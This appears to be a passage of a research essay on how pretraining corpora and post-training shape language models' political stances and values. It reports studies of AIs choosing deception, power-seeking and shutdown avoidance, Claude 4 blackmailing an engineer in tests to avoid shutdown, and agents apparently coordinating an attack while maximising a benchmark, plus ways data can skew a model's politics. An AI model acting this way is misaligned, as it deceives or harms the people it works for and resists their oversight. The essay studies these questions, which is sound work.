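This runs from −1, where every document with an opinion is opposed, to +1, where every one is in favour. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives (839 − 217) / 1,056 = 0.59. These are the scores for two of the corpora, worked out from the study's counts:

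| Policy | RefinedWeb: for / against | RefinedWeb score | The Pile score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 839 / 217 | +0.59 | +0.54 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 2,044 / 641 | +0.52 | +0.51 |
| Larger welfare state | 658 / 310 | +0.36 | +0.37 |
| Open foreign policy (trade, alliances) | 475 / 307 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 234 / 280 | −0.09 | −0.07 |
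| Law and order | 705 / 919 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy (budget cuts) | 287 / 689 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 397 / 1,153 | −0.49 | −0.47 |

On 200 documents that two people had labelled, GPT-5.4 mini had an average precision of 78 per cent (the share of its labels that were right) and an average recall of 84 per cent (the share of true cases it found). Agreement between the two people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.89 on environmental protection but only 0.48 on budget cuts.

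To score the models, the team used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as one in favour of free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negation and a reversal, combined these with 12 sets of instructions and drew 30 answers to each. That makes 2,160 answers per statement, which guards against a model that agrees with whatever it reads. The score of model *m* on policy *p* is then

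$$\text{stance}(p,m) = \frac{1}{|J_p|} \sum_{j \in J_p} a_{p,j}\, r_{m,j}$$

where *J<sub>p</sub>* is the set of statements that bear on the policy, *a* is +1 if agreeing with the statement means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it, and *r* is the model's response, from −1 for disagreement to +1 for agreement.

Across the eight policies, the Olmo 3 base model's scores correlated at 0.92 with those for Dolma 3. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, but only 0.66 for Pythia and The Pile, which isn't statistically significant. The team attributes this to Pythia's many unusable answers. The average is 0.88 when one midtraining comparison and three post-training comparisons are included.

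### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

Models may well take their politics from their training data, but this correlation can hardly establish that they do, even though the figure sounds strong. Five of the seven comparisons involve versions of Olmo 3, so there are really only three cases. Each correlation also rests on only eight points, so a value below about 0.71 could easily arise by chance.

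All the corpora also lean towards the first four of the eight policies in the table and against the last four. A model that fully supported the first four and fully opposed the rest would have scores that correlate at 0.91 with RefinedWeb's, which is higher than the correlation for Falcon 2, a model trained on RefinedWeb. Any model with conventionally left-of-centre answers would therefore pass this test, whatever the source of its politics.

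The corpora resemble each other too closely as well. Ceron and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.96 between the stances of the four pretraining and midtraining corpora, and 0.997 between RefinedWeb and The Pile. This limits how badly a model can match a corpus from another lab. If corpora *A* and *B* have a correlation of *r<sub>AB</sub>*, and *A* and a model *M* have a correlation of *r<sub>AM</sub>*, then

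$$r_{BM} \geq r_{AB}\,r_{AM} - \sqrt{(1 - r_{AB}^2)(1 - r_{AM}^2)}$$

and changing the minus sign before the root to a plus gives the upper limit. Dolma 3 has a correlation of 0.956 with RefinedWeb and 0.92 with the Olmo 3 base model. RefinedWeb's correlation with Olmo 3 must therefore lie between 0.76 and 0.99, even though it was no part of that model's corpus. Given these three models and a pile of corpora, nobody could use the correlations to work out which had trained on which. Ceron and colleagues say plainly that their results are "associative rather than causal".

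All of the corpora favour and oppose the same policies, and this similarity is the more informative result. An institute in Abu Dhabi, a non-profit in Seattle and a loose collective of researchers built them by quite different methods. RefinedWeb is filtered web text, while The Pile is a hand-picked mixture that includes research papers and court opinions. If the politics of the people who select the data determined the politics of the model, corpora from different teams should favour different policies. The simplest explanation for the similarity is that the English-language web leans this way and ordinary filtering doesn't change that. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation changes the strength of stances more than their direction. For instance, The Pile and RefinedWeb differ significantly from both Olmo 3 corpora on free markets and on open foreign policy, but only in degree.

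This is probably the best single piece of evidence against the idea that one team's choices set a model's politics, but it has gaps. The builders of these corpora may share an outlook, or at least a set of tools, since teams borrow each other's filters. The study doesn't compare raw and filtered text from the same crawl, which would show what filtering does. Looking at only eight broad policies could also hide differences on narrower questions. None of the builders had announced a political aim, so the stability of the corpora under ordinary curation is weak evidence of what would happen if someone tried to change their politics.

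A team could balance the left- and right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 by removing only 1.7 per cent of its English prose, all of it left-leaning. Experiments would be needed to find out whether this would change the model's answers.

### Experiments that change the text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on this question in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They used two models that are now outdated, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a 2019 model that fills in missing words. They gathered left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news sites and Reddit, which gave them six corpora of similar size, and removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful. They continued pretraining the models on each corpus and scored the results on the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people between −10 and 10 on an economic and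 a social axis. RoBERTa couldn't answer questions, so they gave it the sentence "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

The models generally moved in the expected direction. Training on left-leaning Reddit posts caused the largest change, moving RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most changes were much smaller. On the 20-point social scale, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on average and news text by 0.64. The researchers also tried to make an extreme model by training RoBERTa on more partisan text for longer, but its scores stayed well short of either end.

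In one case, RoBERTa came out further left on economics after training on right-leaning Reddit posts from after Donald Trump's first inauguration than after training on right-leaning posts from before it. Feng and colleagues suspect that the model had picked up anti-establishment feeling on the American right. A corpus labelled "right" contains its writers' actual beliefs, which may differ from what the person who chose it expected.

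The slant also affected how the models performed when the researchers trained them to detect hate speech. Overall accuracy barely differed between versions of RoBERTa, but the version previously trained on left-leaning Reddit posts did better than the one trained on right-leaning posts at detecting hatred of Black people (89.8 per cent against 88.0) and worse at detecting hatred of white people (85.1 against 86.9).

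Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, tested much newer models and compared Wikipedia with Grokipedia, an encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grokipedia starts from a copy of Wikipedia and uses xAI's model Grok to generate further material, according to Techdirt's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia Quietly Stopped Updating In April. Basically No One Noticed* (2026). The researchers found 52,304 articles on politics and politicians that exist in both, so the topics were the same and only the text differed. They trained two of Alibaba's chat models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on one version or the other.

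Their method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original network frozen. For each matrix of weights *W*, it learns two much thinner matrices, *A* and *B*, and uses

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here *r*, the width of the thin matrices, was 16, and *α*, which sets the size of the adjustment, was 32. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training made one pass through the text, which came to 165 million tokens for the smaller model and 172 million for the larger.

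The researchers then tested how receptive each model was to people with different politics. Simulated users argued with the model for five turns about the statements of the Political Compass. Each type of user argued both for and against every statement, using reasons that fit their politics. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise as a burden on workers, while a right-wing user might oppose it as state overreach. Other models judged whether the tested model had accepted the user's argument by the end without a real reservation. The table gives the difference in acceptance rates between left-wing and right-wing users in percentage points, holding constant whether the user argued for or against the statement and several other factors. A positive number means the model accepted the left-wing user's arguments more often.

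| Added training text | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +16.2 | +14.3 |
| Wikipedia | +13.1 | +8.6 |
| Grokipedia | −1.2 | +0.1 |

Grokipedia appears to have removed the gap in both models. Elbouanani and colleagues describe the result for the smaller model as a reversal, but although the figure changed sign, −1.2 isn't significantly different from zero. Removing the gap is still a large effect from a small amount of text, and it is causal evidence, which the correlations can't provide.

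Only part of the change came from Grokipedia's politics. Wikipedia also narrowed the gap, by 3.1 points in the smaller model and 5.7 in the larger. In Qwen3-32B, about two fifths of the total change would have happened with ordinary encyclopedia articles. The two versions also differ in more than slant, because Grok wrote much of Grokipedia and the text may contain some of its habits as an assistant. The test measured whose arguments a model accepts, which is related to the model's own stance on a policy but not the same.

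Before any added training, all four models in the wider study, Meta's Llama 3 and three versions of Alibaba's Qwen, favoured left-wing users. One would expect models from an American and a Chinese company to share this lean if it came mostly from text that both companies had used, although similar post-training could also explain it.

### Continued training and a full pretraining run

Both experiments trained an existing model further on chosen text. Someone who selects pretraining data has much less control over the result.

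In continued training, the chosen text comes last, so no later training dilutes its effect. Every article in the Grokipedia experiment was also about politics, whereas only about 6 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3 have a political leaning. A team that changed the balance within that 6 per cent would alter each step of pretraining far less than the experiment did, and midtraining and post-training would still follow.

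On the other hand, a full pretraining run lasts much longer. The 172 million tokens in the larger Qwen3 experiment equal 0.003 per cent of the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3. A slight slant over trillions of tokens might have more effect than a strong one over millions, but Feng and colleagues found that more partisan text brought diminishing returns. Neither team trained a model from scratch on a corpus with a different political balance, so their results can't settle the question. They do show that text alone can easily shift a model's political lean, so a deliberate attempt to shift it is more likely to succeed through continued training or a late change to the midtraining mix.

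### Elon Musk's plan for Grok

Elon Musk has said openly that he wants to change the politics of the corpus used to train his model, Grok. *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok to rewrite* (Ngo, 2025) reports that he announced on X on 20 June 2025 that the next version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain the model on the result. Musk complained that any model trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage".

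The errors Musk had in mind were at least partly political. According to Business Today's *Too much garbage* (2025), he had earlier said that existing models suffered from an ideological "mind virus". He now asked users to send in "divisive facts" for training, meaning politically incorrect statements that he considered true. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge* adds that he had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media".

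That complaint is evidence about the main hypothesis. Musk held strong political views and controlled the company, but by his own account its model still repeated the mainstream press. His control was not enough to pass his values into Grok. This is roughly what we would expect from the similarity between corpora, since a team that trains on the web gets the web's politics unless it works to change them.

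The plan was technically feasible, since developers already use models to rewrite training text. Rewriting could also change a corpus far more than filtering does, because a filter can only select from what people have written, while a model with political instructions could reverse a document's stance. But Grok had been trained on the same media that Musk distrusted, so the corrections would depend heavily on the instructions and who checked the results.

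It is unclear whether xAI went through with it. Grok 4 came out the following month, and *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists its training datasets and methods as undisclosed. The company said only that pretraining had used mathematics, code and other data. Grokipedia, which followed later in 2025, is the closest public thing to a rewritten body of knowledge, but xAI doesn't appear to have said whether Grok trains on it. Techdirt found in August 2026 that the site had stopped updating in April. It was accepting edits again by the start of October, according to the Chinese technology news report *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (IT之家, 2026).

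Musk's announcements about Grok's data in 2026 have mostly concerned engineering. IT之家's *马斯克：SpaceX的工程数据将被用于训练Grok大模型* (2026) reports that in July he said the next model would train on SpaceX's engineering data, except for material under American arms-export controls. Grok 4.5, released that month, had already been trained on data from the coding tool Cursor. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026) reports that in August he told employees Grok would learn from their work and called them its "parents". He evidently believes that a model comes to resemble the people whose text it is trained on, but his belief isn't evidence that Grok has.

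xAI has also used a quicker method that leaves the corpus alone. The Decoder reports that in February 2025 an employee changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to make it ignore sources that described Musk or Trump as spreaders of misinformation. The company confirmed the change and said that nobody had authorised it. Outsiders who notice a political shift in Grok's answers therefore can't assume that the training data caused it.

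### Text that governments supply

A state can influence the politics of a corpus it did not build. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language documents in a large open corpus matched text that the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent in some cases.

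Even small amounts of such text can affect a model. Researchers further pretrained an older Llama model on as few as 6,400 of these documents, then compared its answers in Chinese with those of the original model. The further-trained model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80 per cent of the time. This too was continued training, so the effect may be smaller in a full pretraining run.

A developer who decides not to filter for politics still trains on political content, and where a government controls the press, that government has had a large part in writing it. Removing this material is also a political decision, because someone has to distinguish state propaganda from ordinary news that happens to favour the government.

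## Can moral views and ideas about AI be put into a model through its corpus?

The political experiments took models that other people had already trained and trained them further on added text. Two other teams pretrained models from scratch on altered corpora. One team changed what the text said about AI, and the other added a moral commentary. Anthropic has tried a related method on versions of Claude.

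### Changing what a corpus says about AI

The web has many stories and articles in which AIs deceive people, seize power or refuse to be switched off. Developers tell an assistant that it is an AI, so a model trained to continue text might act like the AIs in those stories and articles. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. The misaligned actions in their tests include deceiving developers, gathering power and avoiding shutdown.

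The researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of filtered web text from the DCLM project, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They left one corpus unchanged. For another, they used a blocklist to remove general talk about AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000. The list caught 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. The last two corpora combined the ordinary text with about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs chose badly in one corpus and well in the other.

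Several language models wrote nearly 15 million of these documents, including research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and film plots. Each document also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

The test consisted of 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they show whether what the model learned carried over to new situations.

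This table gives the share of misaligned choices. The assistants in the last column had a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Corpus | Base model, matching questions | Base model, other questions | Assistant, matching questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Talk about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

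Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and the effect extended to the other questions. Adding bad examples raised the rate by only six points on the matching questions and not at all on the others.

The figure of 45 per cent sounds more alarming than it is. The team asked every question with the two options in both orders, so a model that guesses, or always picks the first option, scores 50 per cent. If a model guesses on a share *g* of the questions and picks the misaligned action on a share *m* of the rest, its measured rate is

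$$(1-g)\,m + \frac{g}{2}$$

Scores of 45 and 51 per cent are therefore close to what a model would get if it barely understood the questions. The ordinary base model also had the strongest tendency to choose answers by their position, so part of the gap between it and the filtered model may come from more guessing rather than worse values. But guessing can't explain a score of 9 per cent.

### After post-training

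Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, based on the Olmo 3 recipe, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by about 270,000 preference judgements. The gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples narrowed from 36 points to 25. A gap may have remained partly because the 150,000 safety conversations in that training were mostly about refusing dangerous requests rather than about AIs seeking power.

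The model trained on examples of AI behaving badly doesn't fit the theory. After post-training, it made misaligned choices 21 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn a lot about bad behaviour before post-training can suppress it. But that explanation is incomplete at best, because when they added the bad examples only near the end of base training, the resulting assistants made misaligned choices 42 to 43 per cent of the time, more often than the ordinary one.

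In the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, the misalignment rate of the model with bad examples fell sharply, although the share of bad examples in its text hadn't changed. The team found no obvious mistake in the set-up. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, and they could afford only one run of each, so it's hard to tell how much of this would happen again. The result is discouraging for anyone who wants to predict a model's character from its corpus, because the text clearly had an effect, but nobody could have guessed its direction from the content.

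Ordinary methods can also produce scores this good. The Allen Institute's own assistants of similar size, trained without the added documents, made misaligned choices 13 per cent (Olmo 3) and 8 per cent (Olmo 2) of the time with the same system prompt.

### Adding moral reflections

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted comments into some of their documents without changing the original wording. They started with about 500 million documents (500 billion tokens) from Dolma 3 and used a classifier to score each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). They selected every document that scored 3 or more, then added an equal amount of randomly chosen safer text so that the comments wouldn't appear only in harmful material. This gave them 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the total.

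One of Alibaba's Qwen models read each selected document up to a random point and inserted a short first-person reflection. In it, the model judged the preceding text by a constitution (a written statement of the values a developer wants its model to have) and cited relevant articles. A special marker before each reflection signalled a change of speaker. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up only about 0.55 per cent of the training text, but they appeared in the same voice across every kind of subject.

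During training, the model learned from the reflections in the same way as from everything else. The quantity it minimises is

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *p* is the probability the model gives to token *x<sub>t</sub>* after reading the tokens before it. The mask *m<sub>t</sub>* is 1 if the model should learn to predict that token and 0 if it only reads it. Here the mask was 0 for the marker and 1 for both the document and the reflection.

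The team trained several models with 3 billion parameters each. One was trained without the reflections, and another learned nothing from the harmful documents. A third was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, a fourth only in midtraining, and a fifth in both. All received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations.

The researchers tested which values each model prioritised by giving it dilemmas with two options, each favouring certain values. In one, an AI discovers that the trial results for a life-saving drug are fabricated. It can report this, which favours truthfulness, or stay silent so that patients keep the drug, which favours care. The team ranked 16 values for each model by converting its choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which players gain points by beating others.

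Models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest, which is closer to the constitution's priorities, while models without early reflections ranked learning and creativity highest. The model with early reflections also chose risky options in the dilemmas, those involving something like deception, 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model, even though none of the added text targeted the dilemmas.

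This is better evidence of a change in values than a score on questions that resemble the training text. But it comes from small models, and the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave each option instead of their written answers, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. The ranking didn't change at all in a smaller experiment with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens.

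### Persona binding

A model can learn a voice in pretraining without using it as an assistant. Minder and colleagues use "persona binding" to mean the step in which post-training connects the assistant to the persona that the reflections created. The idea builds on Marks and colleagues' persona selection model.

The shift in values needed both the early reflections and post-training conversations in the same style. In the main experiments, the assistant in those conversations answered the user and also reflected on its values in the first person, with the same constitution as a guide. When post-training instead used the original answers to the same requests, which had no such reflections, the early reflections no longer gave the model its advantage on the risky dilemmas. The ordinary model also received the matched conversations, but its ranking of values didn't change.

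Another test shows that the assistant learned some of its citations of the constitution from its pretraining corpus, though citing an article is very different from acting on it. The team removed every conversation that cited a particular article from the post-training data, repeated the post-training, and asked questions that should bring the article up. Averaged over five articles, the model with early reflections still cited the missing article 21 per cent as often as it had after the full post-training, while the ordinary model never cited it.

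Binding depends more on the style of safety training than on the amount. Varying the share of safety conversations from nothing to 60 per cent had little effect on the models' values. Further training on chemistry lessons weakened those values in every model, but they remained stronger in the models with early reflections.

Persona binding makes an accidental transfer of values less likely. The people who choose pretraining data usually don't write the post-training conversations, so a preference that enters through the corpus may stay in a voice the model can imitate but seldom uses. If the two groups share an outlook, their texts might match by accident. Minder and colleagues matched theirs deliberately, using the same writing model and constitution for both, so their experiment doesn't show how close an accidental match would have to be.

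### Early or late in training

The two teams reached different conclusions about when the added text matters most. Tice and colleagues tried adding their documents throughout base training, only in midtraining (the last 9 per cent of it), or in a final extra stage of 1 billion tokens. The late versions used about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, and the full version used 5.5 billion. These are the shares of misaligned choices on the matching questions, with the same system prompt as before for the assistants:

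| When the documents came | Good examples: base model | Good examples: assistant | Bad examples: base model | Bad examples: assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 34% | 45% | 34% |
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Midtraining only | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| Final extra stage | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

With the system prompt, adding good examples only in midtraining gave the assistant about four fifths of the full benefit. Without the prompt it gave only about half, so the claim that late training captures most of the benefit depends on whether the system prompt is used. The final extra stage did nearly as well as the full treatment in both cases, with a tenth or less of the synthetic text.

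Minder and colleagues found that instilling values required early exposure. Their midtraining version contained the same reflections but did no better than the ordinary model on the risky dilemmas. The early version's lead over the midtraining one also grew with the size of the experiment, from about 4 points to 19. That trend comes from only two sizes, and the team increased the model and the corpus together, so it isn't clear which mattered.

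Neither the scale of the experiments nor the quantity of documents explains the disagreement. Both teams pretrained on 500 billion tokens, and Tice's models had more than twice as many parameters as Minder's, so if early exposure always mattered more in larger experiments, it should have mattered more for Tice. Minder's late version received every reflection and still failed, while Tice's late version received a fraction of the documents and mostly succeeded.

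A more likely explanation is that the added texts taught different things. Tice's documents describe how AIs behave in particular situations, and in the test, the model is told it is an AI and put in a similar situation. A model can learn a description like that quickly, even late in training, much as the model in the Pangolin experiment learned that a certain assistant answers in German. Minder's reflections never state what an AI would do in a given dilemma, so the model has to infer a set of values from millions of comments on unrelated subjects, which may take longer. The results on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful help out of a model) fit this explanation. Refusing a harmful request is a fairly specific habit, and reflections in midtraining alone protected Minder's models at least as well as early ones did.

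Minder's late version may have done badly partly because of its masking, and not only because it came late. In midtraining, the loss mask was 0 for the documents around the reflections, so the model read those documents but learned only from the reflections. It had already learned from the documents earlier. In a separate small experiment, the team let a model learn from the reflections but not from the harmful documents they accompanied, and it followed the constitution hardly better than an ordinary model. Reflections may work best when a model learns them together with the text they comment on.

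If text added late in training is enough, a small team can revise a model's outlook in midtraining without repeating the expensive earlier training. If values need early exposure, the people who build the main corpus have more influence, and their mistakes cost more to correct. Nobody has yet compared both kinds of text using the same training schedule and the same tests.

### Anthropic's documents and stories

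Anthropic already uses added documents in its commercial models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's response to a failure in Claude 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers think its safety training, mostly ordinary chat, hadn't prepared it to act on its own with tools. In such cases, they think, it acted on expectations about AI that it had learned in pretraining, probably in large part from science fiction. Claude also behaved worse in a related test about sabotaging research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation.

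To change those expectations, the researchers had language models write documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that live up to it. They trained a base model on this text after pretraining but before any chat training or reinforcement learning. The model still learned by predicting documents, so the method most resembles Tice's final extra stage.

Training on a large set of these documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed an AI handling a difficult conversation. In separate runs on a smaller Claude model, the improvement from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used the techniques from this research in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. The people who wrote the constitution therefore pass their values to a commercial model partly through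 text that looks like part of a corpus, though they do so deliberately and publish the constitution.

The success with fiction is a little surprising, because when Tice and colleagues added an AI companion to public-domain novels, including *Huckleberry Finn*, the stories helped much less than their direct accounts of AIs making high-stakes choices. The companion was often a minor character, so most of the words described plot and scenery. Anthropic's stories narrate the AI's reasons and inner life, and its models are probably far more capable. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know which features of a story make it work.

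They also found a method that needs much less text than the stories. Post-training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma cut the average misalignment rate on three such tests from 22 per cent to about zero. The stories had a smaller effect on these tests, so the corpus is not obviously the strongest way to give a model values.

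After training on the constitution documents, a model gave different answers depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. This looks like incomplete binding, meaning that the model had learned what Claude is supposed to believe without fully adopting those beliefs as its own.

### From purpose-written text to ordinary selection

All three teams wrote text to change a model. In Tice's experiment, each of the 2,671 matching questions had about 2,800 documents on its situation, all favouring the same answer. Together, the documents made up 1 per cent of the corpus, about 25 times the share of Wikipedia and Wikibooks in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Selecting one kind of web page over another does not produce text this concentrated or consistent.

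Tice's filtered corpus comes closest to ordinary curation, since the team only chose which existing documents to drop. The filtering lowered misaligned choices by 14 points in the base model, but by only 6 after post-training. A developer who blocked talk about AI for an unrelated reason might cause a similar change without noticing. But the blocklist removed nearly a tenth of the corpus, all selected by one theme, and most personal preferences would lead to a much smaller and less systematic cut.

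The added documents also had a narrow effect. Tice and colleagues gave their base models a personality questionnaire and found hardly any differences in traits such as openness, extraversion and agreeableness. The model trained on good examples scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy than the ordinary one, but post-training removed most of the differences in such traits. If documents deliberately added to make up 1 per cent of the corpus barely changed a model's general personality, an engineer's preference for a certain kind of essay probably changes it even less. The comparison isn't exact, because the documents concerned power and deception, whereas a quality filter affects the style of nearly every page.

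Multiple-choice questions may also miss a lot. A model can pick the honest option from a pair and still deceive someone in a long task, and these small models couldn't carry out long tasks at all. Anthropic's larger models could act in a simulated company, so the drop in blackmail is more convincing than a change in multiple-choice answers. But the tests covered only a handful of staged situations, and Anthropic designed both the training and the tests.

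### A dispute over what models should learn about themselves

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, objects to some of the content that Anthropic puts into this kind of training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* describes the constitution as a crucial part of training that directly shapes the model's behaviour. The constitution is about 20,000 words long, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) in *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast, and Anthropic also uses it in supervised learning and reinforcement learning. It says "We are not sure whether Claude is a moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally for their own sake, and adds that the issue is live enough to call for caution.

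*A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) argues that this text trains Claude to believe that it may be conscious and may deserve rights. Suleyman expects a capable system with such beliefs to resist control. To show how hard control already is, he points to an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents, told only to maximise a benchmark score, coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. He asks readers to imagine the same agents also believing that people had wrongly imprisoned them. When an interviewer asked him whether Microsoft would ever adopt a similar approach to model welfare, he answered, "No. Not while I'm around" (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings*, 2026).

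Anthropic views the evidence differently. Its *Exploring model welfare* (2025) describes whether models could be conscious as an open question that is difficult both philosophically and scientifically. The company thinks it should address the question now because models can communicate, plan and pursue goals. Suleyman replies that consciousness probably depends on biology, since it seems to have evolved to keep living bodies stable, and models have no bodies to keep alive. He considers talk of uncertainty a false balance.

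His best argument is that if a company trains a model on text that expresses uncertainty about whether the model has an inner life, the model's own expressions of uncertainty are no evidence that it does. In his words, "The ambiguity is designed in." This argument doesn't depend on who is right about consciousness. It also applies to a model that has learned to deny having feelings, because its denials would reflect its training too.

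Suleyman's claim about control is empirical and so far untested. None of the three studies varied what a corpus said about the welfare of AIs. Tice's method would suit the question well, since a team could add documents on the subject to one corpus, leave them out of another, and compare how the models respond to shutdown. Anthropic's results are slight evidence against the claim. Some of the stories that Kutasov and colleagues used describe an AI with an inner monologue, emotions and healthy boundaries, the kind of humanlike portrayal Suleyman warns about. Adding the stories cut blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. But an AI that sets boundaries in a conversation is a milder idea than an AI with rights, and these tests don't cover what a much more capable model might do.

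Both sides assume that training a model on text about itself affects its behavior, but they disagree about what that text should contain. Leaving the subject out of the constitution would not make the model neutral, because the web contains plenty of arguments about machine consciousness. Microsoft has taken its own position in a draft code of conduct for its models, which it opened to public consultation in September 2026 (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The draft constrains both training and deployment, according to *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (Daws, 2026). Reece (2026), a blogger who likes the draft, quotes its opening premise that "people matter more than AI".

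## How much of this survives later training?

Users meet a model only after post-training, which may preserve, change or hide what the model learned from its corpus. Some researchers think pretraining fixes a model's main dispositions and post-training only adjusts how they show. Others think post-training sets the assistant's values, so the corpus matters little as long as it is large and varied. The experiments with purpose-written text support a view between these two. Part of the effect that Tice and colleagues produced outlasted post-training, while the values in Minder's experiment reached the assistant only with matching conversations.

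Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, followed by preference tuning on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers, for instance when a program confirms that a calculation is right.

### Following a model through post-training

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, published in July 2026 by researchers in the MATS programme, supports the second position. They tested the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant at five points: as a base model, after fine-tuning on worked reasoning, after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, after preference tuning, and after reinforcement learning.

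At each point the model answered 43,960 requests, each of which pulled between two of 265 values. The values range from "luxury" to "trauma responsiveness". Claude Opus 4 had written sample answers for each request, from strongly opposed to strongly in favour of each value, and a judge model used them as a scale to rate Olmo's answer. The value with the higher rating won. The researchers then fitted a score *s* to every value so that

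$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

and ranked the values by score. On average each value took part in about 330 of these contests.

The ranking of the 265 values changed most during fine-tuning on conversations and during preference tuning. It changed less during fine-tuning on reasoning, and least during reinforcement learning, perhaps because Olmo's reinforcement learning rewarded only answers that a program could check. The base model complied with harmful requests, as a program that continues text would. Fine-tuning included examples of refusing such requests, and it raised protective values such as age-appropriateness. Preference tuning lowered them again, so safety ranked low in the finished model, although the developers had curated the data. Part of this movement comes from changes in how often the model refuses, which affect many values at once.

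The starting point can still matter when post-training changes a model's values a lot. Suppose two base models start 20 points apart on some value, and the same post-training moves both of them by 50 points. Post-training caused most of the movement, but the two assistants still end up 20 points apart because of pretraining. The Olmo study followed one base model, so it can show when values move but not what a different corpus would have done.

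One of its side experiments does suggest that the starting point matters. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 16,000 of Olmo's preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the better and worse answers swapped. Swapping didn't change the size of the difference within each pair. But the swapped pairs, which pushed the model further towards safety, changed its values more than the original pairs, which pushed against what fine-tuning had just taught it.

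Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tested more models on narrower questions. They took four base models, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3, and fine-tuned each on two popular datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and an OpenAI assistant, while Alpaca consists of synthetic tasks and answers. The team asked 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and drew five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. If *v<sub>t</sub>*(*T*)<sub>*s*</sub> is the average probability of stance *s* on topic *T* at training step *t*, the drift between two steps is

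$$M_s(t, t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

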